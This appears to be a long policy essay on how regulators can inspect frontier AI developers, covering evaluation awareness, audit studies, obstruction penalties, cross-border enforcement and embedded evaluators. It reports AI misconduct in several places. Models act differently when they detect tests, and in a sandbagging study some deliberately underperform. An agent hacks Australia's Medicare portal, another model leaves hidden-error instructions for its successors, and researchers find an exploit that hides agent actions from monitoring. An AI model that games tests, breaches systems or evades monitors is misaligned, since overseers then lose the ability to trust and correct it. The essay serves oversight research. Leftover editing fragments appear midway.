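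The list must come from a source the company did not select. If officials drew their sample from the company's export, they would find every sampled record there, however much the company had left out. METR avoided this by drawing its 100 messages from the agents' message board rather than from the transcripts OpenAI had picked. In the hypothetical case, the company whose servers the agents broke into should have its own log of their connections, but that log won't show agents that never reached those servers.

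A cloud host's bills can help officials check whether a developer's logs are complete. If the host charged for 10,000 machine-hours and the logs account for only 9,200, the officials can ask what the machines did for the other 800. If the developer owns its machines, there are no such bills, and the officials would have to use the records of its scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines. The developer controls those records too, but it keeps them for another purpose, and changing them to match altered transcripts would take some effort.

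Even complete records can make a model look better than it is if the company tested many versions and released one that passed. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist made this objection to Anthropic's published account of testing Claude 4. As nostalgebraist reads it, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide the training. The released version would then be bound to pass most of the tests, whether or not the underlying problem remained.

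If a flawed snapshot has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent flawed snapshots passes. Snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower. Using test results to improve a model is sensible and may well make it safer. To find out whether it did make the model safer, officials can ask for the results from every snapshot and then run a test the company has never used.

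The same records could show when a problem began. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But it also acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn, so officials would need the developers' staff to explain the snapshots.

### Different behaviour under test

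Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 vehicles from the 2009 to 2016 model years whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

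DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software after independent analysis. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' emissions on the road, without needing Volkswagen's help. Checking the cars' identity or looking for missing records would not have exposed the software, because the laboratory had the right cars and could measure their emissions accurately.

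The regulators did need Volkswagen's help to learn how far the problem went. In early November 2015, the EPA accused the group of using such software in certain cars with a larger diesel engine from 2014 onwards. Later that month, company officials told the agency that the software had been in every American model with that engine since 2009. Volkswagen eventually agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

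Volkswagen's software was designed to recognise tests, but an AI model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites experiments on OpenAI's o3 model as its main evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

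A more recent result points the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

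Agents succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured whether they respected warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose to them substantially improved or worsened the results, depending on whether the description was true. The tests only approximately matched real cases, but officials clearly can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model is always somewhat worse than it looks.

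The effect may also vary between versions of a model. A researcher writing as peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment. Adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative.

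Officials can look for evaluation awareness in several ways. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, counts how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested, and separately asks them to tell tests from real use. Counting mentions can miss many cases of awareness. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%.

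Officials can also check the test itself before relying on it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given test. But some tests will always be recognisable. An agent put in charge of a nuclear power station can reasonably suspect a test, because companies probably don't use such models there yet. A test can also become outdated. According to Infobae's summary of *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI reported that each generation of models recognises tests more easily.

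Comparing the test with records of real use is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. For a released product, officials can also open an ordinary customer account and give the model realistic tasks, but that would tell them little about an unreleased model.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw chain of thought, its internal activity, and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to fine-tune the model. It also wants them to have any tool the developer uses to make a model less aware that it is being tested. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in better access. It advises assuming that evaluation awareness materially affects every test done without such access, which is more than Hsu and Arnesen's results support. But the experiments on o3 did require access to its reasoning, which an ordinary account wouldn't have provided.

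### How much access the checks need

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an auditor's results improve with access to a model's internals, more queries and more computing power. To represent the auditor, they used a small neural network called a probe, which they trained on examples with known answers and tested on new ones. They repeated this 64 times for each combination of resources.

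| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How much do the model's average predictions differ between two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
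| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries and computing power | Access to internals | Access to one internal layer |

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Further levels added the score or probabilities behind the answer, and then the hidden layers (the stages of the model's internal calculation), starting with the one closest to the output.

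For fairness, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough answers.

For the other tasks, the researchers measured how often the probe would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the substitution task, a probe given only the answers stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so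 even full access did not guarantee detection. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

In the lie task, the models judged whether statements were true, and some had instructions to deceive. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. For Mistral, however, deeper layers kept improving the score, and more transcripts could make up for missing access.

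The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the score was close to chance. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the training examples.

Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with five input values and a yes-or-no answer, so their results may not carry over to frontier models. Someone checking the answers couldn't tell which question produced a bare "yes", but might notice that a substituted paragraph didn't fit the question. The third task used real language models, but the researchers knew which replies were lies. An official investigating a developer wouldn't have a list of known lies to train a probe on.

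The study still gives officials a reason to match the access they demand to the question they are investigating, as the European Commission's rules already require. They could hardly justify demanding a model's internals to measure a fairness gap, but they would have a reasonable case if they suspected the company of substituting answers. To look for lies, they might need only the internal activity from one layer of the model, which a developer may hand over more readily than the weights.

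Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues. A team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

Later work makes the case for internal access less clear. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% when a second model helped it generate varied text for the target to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall. But the best tool worked without the usual chat format, so officials might still need special access from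 the company.

Hidden abilities may be harder to find than hidden behaviours. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team, with access to the models' internals, spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly identified all three normal models as deliberately underperforming. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

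Training was more useful for revealing what the models could do. Training on a single correct example from the same test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it didn't reliably show which ones had been underperforming. That matters less to an official who wants to know how dangerous a model could be. But these models had been built to underperform, and one that learned to do so by itself might respond differently to training.

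### Which checks need staff

| Doubt | What officials can do without the company's staff | What they need staff for |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Compare answers with a reference copy, if they have one | Locating the weights, rerunning recorded inputs, setting up secure hardware |
| Missing records | Draw a sample from a victim's logs or a host's bills | Finding the matching records, explaining the scheduler, listing every snapshot |
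| Different behaviour under test | Use the released product through an ordinary account | Providing raw reasoning, internal activity, training access and records of real use |

Officials should start with the checks in the middle column, partly because the results help them judge what staff tell them later. If the victim's log lists 40 connections and an engineer can account for only 31, officials can ask about the other nine. But most of these checks depend on a released product or on traces left outside the company. If an unreleased model misbehaves only inside the developer's network, there may be neither, and officials would have to rely almost entirely on the company's staff and records.

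## Refusal, obstruction and evidence held abroad

Regulators have more trouble with hidden resistance than with open refusal. In the hypothetical case, the officials have asked about nine connections the engineer could not explain, and the company has promised to reply in due course. It may be looking for the records, or stalling while someone deletes them.

### From open refusal to unhelpful compliance

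An open refusal is easy to prove because the company usually gives its reasons in a letter. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", so the Commission doesn't have to prove any other breach. If someone obstructs an inspection of an AI system, Article 75a, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires national authorities to help the AI Office, calling the police where appropriate. The police can get inspectors into a building, but they can't run the model for them. A company can challenge a decision it thinks is unlawful in the EU's courts, but must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

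Deliberate delay is harder to prove because many delays are genuine. A pattern, such as a company asking for clarification the day before every deadline, is stronger evidence than a single missed date. The regulator can ask the person doing the work to explain in writing what remains. In competition cases, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does not comply. Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers fines on model developers, has no such daily penalty, so the Commission has to decide when a delay has become a failure to comply.

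Deletion leaves a gap, such as a log that stops or a conversation with only one side. The regulator can look for backups, the other person's copy or the cloud host's records. If the company routinely deletes all transcripts after 30 days, a gap from before the preservation order may be innocent. After the order, the company should have to explain any gap.

A company can also put records out of reach without deleting them. Journalists have reported that Uber staff at headquarters remotely locked or disconnected computers in several foreign offices when officials arrived to search them. Competition inspectors can have computers disconnected from the network on arrival, which helps protect files stored on a laptop from remote locking. Disconnecting computers at an AI developer's sales office would be a mistake if the logs are on a server in another country, because the officials would cut off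 their own access to them.

The information in a partial answer may be true. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. The Commission later found that automatic matching had already been technically possible and that Facebook staff had known this. To make partial answers riskier, a regulator can require a signed statement that the answer is complete, with a list of the systems searched and the people consulted. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information.

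Formal compliance without useful help is the hardest form of obstruction to detect. An engineer may attend, load the right model and run the test with settings nobody in the company would choose. The best evidence of this is usually the company's own earlier results. If its safety team got a score of 60% in May and the same model scores 35% on the same test for the regulator, the company has to explain the difference. But the regulator will struggle to prove that a poor run was deliberate unless a message shows that a manager told the engineer not to try. Often its best response is to make a second, more specific demand based on what it learned from the first.

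### Fines and what withholding is worth

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access for an evaluation, ignores a formal request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99(5), which Article 75a applies to AI systems, sets a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that blocks a door during an inspection might argue that Article 99(5) doesn't apply because it has supplied no information.

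Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion last year. The maximum fine would be €600 million under Article 101 and €200 million under Article 99(5). The developer is hiding a test result that would lead the Commission to delay its new model in Europe by six months. Releasing the model without that delay would bring in an extra €500 million, of which the developer would keep 60% after costs, so hiding the result is worth €300 million.

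If the company expects the maximum fine of €600 million, it gains from hiding the result only when the chance of getting caught is below 50%. But the Commission has rarely imposed fines close to the maximum for obstruction in competition and merger cases, where the limit is generally 1% of turnover.

| Company and year of fine | What happened | Fine | Approximate share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
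| E.ON Energie, 2008 | A seal on a room was broken overnight | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux, 2011 | An employee broke a seal on an office door | €8 million | Under 0.1% |
| EPH and a related company, 2012 | Staff failed to keep an email account blocked and diverted incoming emails | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
| Facebook, 2017 | The company gave misleading information about matching accounts | €110 million | 0.4% |
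| International Flavors and Fragrances, 2024 | A senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

At the 0.15% that International Flavors and Fragrances paid, the developer's fine would be €30 million, a tenth of what it gained, so on these figures even certain detection would not deter it. Fines deter a fast-growing company even less, because the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover. If the developer's turnover was only €8 billion last year, the maximum under Article 101 is €240 million, still less than the €300 million it gained.

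The Commission could also fine the developer for whatever breach it was hiding. In competition cases, when the Commission treats obstruction as an aggravating circumstance, it generally increases the main fine by 10% to 30%, according to Orrick. The developer also risks losing its customers' trust, which may be worth more than any of these sums. But a six-month lead over a competitor is probably worth more to the developer than a small fine for obstruction alone would cost.

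In the E.ON case, the Commission also did not have to show that anyone had entered the sealed room or taken a document. E.ON suggested that vibration, the seal's age or a cleaning product had damaged the seal, but the EU's courts rejected its appeals. An AI regulator could likewise argue that altering a model after an order to preserve it is a breach, even if no one can show what the alteration destroyed.

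Besides imposing fines, the Commission can ask a developer under Article 93 of the AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and in urgent cases it can use interim measures to keep a model off the market. A refusal to give access might itself count as the infringement that interim measures require, but the Commission would still need evidence of a risk of serious damage.

### Penalties for individuals

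A fine on a company may make little difference to the manager who chose to obstruct. British and Australian law can also punish individuals.

In Britain, Ofcom can require a company that runs an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information notice. That manager can commit an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from breaking the rules on such notices. Anyone who knowingly gives false information in response to a notice, or destroys required information to keep it from Ofcom, risks up to two years in prison. The company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. British workplace safety law also makes it an offence to prevent someone from answering an inspector's compulsory question, so a manager who tells an engineer to stay silent may be personally liable.

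Australian penalties vary widely with the power an official uses. Under the standard regulatory powers, someone who refuses to answer questions during a search under a monitoring warrant faces a fine of roughly A$10,000, a small sum for a highly paid engineer. Someone who defies a magistrate's order to help police get into a computer can go to prison for up to five years, or ten if the investigation concerns a serious offence.

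Criminal penalties may be most useful before anyone breaks the law, because an engineer can cite them when a manager asks for a misleading answer. But they can fall on a junior employee who followed unclear instructions, which is a good reason to aim them at deliberate acts and at the managers responsible. They also work poorly against people who live abroad and don't plan to enter the country that imposes them.

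### X and the French prosecutors

In July 2025, X openly refused a French demand for information about its recommendation algorithm. The case began that January, when Paris prosecutors received two reports alleging that the algorithm was being used for foreign interference. The prosecutor's office says it checked the reports, took contributions from French researchers, and brought in the gendarmerie on 9 July (Parquet de Paris, 2025).

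The prosecutors sent X a judicial request ten days later. X called the investigation political and said it had a legal right to refuse access to its "recommendation algorithm and real-time data", according to ThePrint. The prosecutors said that they had asked for information about the algorithm, not for private data, and that X had not officially replied, as FBC News' *Paris prosecutors* (2025) reports. Penalties for not complying with such a request range from a fine to charges of obstruction, according to Dawn's *X says it won’t cooperate with politically motivated French probe* (2025).

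Investigators searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026. The Parquet de Paris (2026) also invited Elon Musk, X's owner, and Linda Yaccarino, its former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and summoned staff for the same week. The Wall Street Journal reported that, shortly before 20 April, the US Justice Department told the French authorities it would not help (CNA, *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk’s X*). The department's letter reportedly called the investigation an attempt to regulate free expression through criminal law. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report.

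Musk did not attend, Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) reported. The prosecutors said that neither he nor Yaccarino had to attend and that their absence did not delay the case, according to Bernama's *France Opens Judicial Probe Into Musk and X After Interview No-Show* (2026).

The case passed to investigating judges in May. By then, the Parquet de Paris (2026) listed offences including complicity in organised distribution of sexual images of minors and unlawful collection of personal data. According to The Straits Times' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, the prosecutors wanted the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If any of them ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*,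 reported on 28 August that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

France has searched an office in Paris, widened its case and made travel riskier for the people involved. None of these accounts mentions X explaining its algorithm to the investigators. The people who could explain it may work in the United States, and the search could not bring them to France.

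The American government has also sought to intervene in a separate EU case. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and on 24 September 2026 the United States applied to join the cases on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The EU said the next day that it was ready to defend the fine (CP24, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*, 2026).

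### When everything is in California

A frontier developer could put a foreign regulator in a similar position. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case has a sales office in Dublin, while its engineers, weights and logs are in California.

| What the regulator wants | What it can do at home | What usually needs American help |
|---|---|---|
| A valid demand and payment of any fine | Serve the local representative or subsidiary, and collect from the company's local assets | Collecting from the company's American accounts |
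| Logs | Order the subsidiary to produce what its own staff can open | Taking logs from servers in California |
| Answers from engineers | Question local staff, and interview willing engineers by video | Making an engineer in California answer |
| A test of an unreleased model | Demand access from the company and fine it for refusing, if the law covers the model | Entering the developer's premises or ordering its staff to run the model |

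The AI Act requires developers outside the Union to appoint a representative there. The representative must keep the technical documentation, answer requests from the AI Office and cooperate with it. But the representative may be a law firm that has no access to the model and no one who understands it, so it is more useful for receiving demands than for providing technical help. A subsidiary may know more, particularly if some of its engineers can log in to the main systems.

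A country can impose a duty to help on a company with no local office. Belgian courts fined Skype €30,000 for failing to help investigators intercept calls, although it was based in Luxembourg and said it was technically unable to do so. The courts rejected the technical defence because Skype had created the difficulty through the way it organised its service, but the conviction did not give investigators a recording of the calls.

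Foreign authorities can ask for American help in several ways. Mutual legal assistance treaties let prosecutors request evidence for criminal cases, but they are little use for most administrative audits, and the American government can refuse requests on certain grounds. In some consumer protection cases, the FTC can choose to use its own investigative powers for a foreign agency. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities demand data directly from American communications companies, but only for serious crimes, and not when the target is an American person or company. An order aimed at a developer's own logs would probably fail that last condition.

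A regulator could also ask an American federal court to order testimony or documents for use in a foreign proceeding. In *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that judges may do this for a European Commission competition case, but are not obliged to. The Commission had told the Court that it did not want the documents at issue. Such an order could be the best way to question a reluctant engineer in California, though it would be slow. The procedure is also designed to gather evidence rather than to have someone spend two weeks running a model.

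Without American help, a foreign regulator's sanctions work mainly because the developer wants to keep selling in the regulator's market. American courts have traditionally declined to collect penalties for foreign governments, so a developer with few local assets can ignore a fine if it is prepared to leave. Excluding the developer from the market, or credibly threatening to, may therefore be the only effective way to make it comply.

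In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In January 2025, the same authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, but DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could still run the model.

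Exclusion also harms the country that imposes it. Customers lose a tool they rely on, and the developer may give up a small market rather than comply. The EU has more bargaining power than most, but The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026. Exclusion also makes less sense for an unreleased model, because the developer isn't selling it anywhere. The regulator would have to threaten to exclude the developer's other products, which the law may not allow.

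### The Medicare portal

Australia faced this problem in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website holding statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on emails and text messages released in parliament. On 19 June, the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

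OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email, so OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay.

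A parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States and apologised. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email.

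Australian committees can often summon witnesses, but they can't enforce a summons against someone in California. Officials could learn from the portal's logs which files the agent had opened, but not which model it was, what instructions it had, or what OpenAI's staff knew in August. The released messages came from the government's files and did not include OpenAI's internal records of the test.

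An Australian regulator with powers like Ofcom's could have ordered OpenAI to produce the transcript, and fined it or its managers for refusing. Making an engineer in San Francisco rerun the agent would have been much harder. The Australian government is examining whether the breach broke Australian law and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It is also considering making companies report AI-related security incidents, a requirement OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting duty would address the most obvious failure, but a company could still meet it with a short email unless the law specified what evidence to keep and provide.

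### Whether heavy sanctions backfire

The main objection to heavy sanctions is that they make companies defensive. If a mistaken answer can cost hundreds of millions of euros, lawyers will check every sentence before an official sees it. Engineers may stop writing down their doubts, and a company that discovers a problem may investigate less thoroughly to have less to disclose. This would harm an AI regulator more than most regulators, because it depends heavily on information that staff volunteer.

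The Medicare case suggests that lighter rules don't guarantee openness either. Australia had no special duty to report AI incidents and no large fine for failing to, yet OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the breach. Fear of other legal consequences or bad publicity may have contributed. Kwon explained that the company wanted more facts first, a reason for delay that would be just as tempting under almost any rules.

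Regulators can reduce the problem by imposing lower fines on companies that are honest early than on those that conceal what happened. The Commission halved the fine on International Flavors and Fragrances because the company cooperated after inspectors discovered the deletion, and it took account of Suez's prompt admission that an employee had broken the seal. An AI regulator could likewise reduce the fine for a developer that reports a gap in its transcripts before anyone finds it, and keep its highest fines for deliberate deception.

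Sanctions might even help engineers who want to be candid. If an engineer finds that an export is incomplete and a lawyer would rather wait for the regulator to ask, the engineer can cite the risk of a large fine.

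## Compelled inspection compared with access by agreement

A company can volunteer most of what a regulator would otherwise have to demand. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do this by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer for a period under an agreement with it. Whether such agreements can replace compulsion depends on their terms and on what a company can do if it dislikes the evaluators' findings.

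### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged access for evaluators on 12 September in an essay arguing that developers should slow down. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* quotes his proposal for "ongoing, employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that he offered evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

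Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the evaluators would watch models in training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. It also said no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

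Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but wants pooled or government funding in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Accenture does not meet the letter's standard if that business is significant.

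On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law just by ignoring it, although the FTC might investigate if the broken promise had misled customers.

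### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
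| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss in the later stages of training | Covers OpenAI's existing tests |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training, to find and fix faults | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

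Apollo Research can examine relevant code, datasets and training results, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and can query intermediate checkpoints. This access goes beyond testing the final version of a model, as Apollo had urged. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

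According to the same report, Apollo may examine only agreed claims about particular models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. The intellectual property exception could cover a lot, since a developer can describe almost everything about how it trains models as intellectual property.

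OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

### Whether this is employee-level access

text's source title, if any; there is none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back.

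OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Even employees of a secretive company don't see everything, so the comparison has to specify which employees. Charnock and colleagues suggest staff who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers. Apollo's access to models and training data may come fairly close to theirs, but its access to people does not, because an OpenAI safety researcher presumably doesn't need permission to discuss a problem with a colleague. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, welcoming the agreements and the choice of assessors but saying they fall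 short of what Altman pledged.

The European Commission's powers over models have a similar gap, since they cover employees' tools but do not expressly cover interviews with employees. The Commission can at least ask for internal messages as documents if they are relevant to compliance, while OpenAI's assessors apparently cannot insist on getting them.

### Who controls what the public learns

METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a single assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the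 means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing that it had, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the process and left. The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned removals only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

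METR says that its need for good relations with companies influenced the process. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, which is more worrying than dropping weak claims, something any careful author might do.

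Later agreements gave evaluators worse terms. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to review and approve METR's post. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

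Apollo's terms are better on this point because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would go further, with detailed public reports at least every quarter that the developer could redact only on narrow grounds.

A regulator can write its findings without the company's consent, but it may publish less than METR does. American bank examiners, for example, normally keep their reports on individual banks confidential.

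### The case for each route

| | Access by agreement | Compelled inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whatever the parties negotiate | The regulator decides, within the law's subject |
| Depth | Can include training runs and unreleased models | Employee-level access to models in the EU, with doubts about unreleased ones |
| Candour | Staff may volunteer information, within the company's rules | Staff may have to answer, but have more reason to be guarded |
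| Speed | Fast if the company is willing | Slower, but possible without the company's consent |
| Continuity | Can be permanent, but the company can end it | Officials can return, though often only with a new decision or warrant |
| Publication | The company can usually redact | The regulator decides, subject to secrecy law |
| Independence | Evaluators need the next invitation | Officials don't, but may need experts who do |

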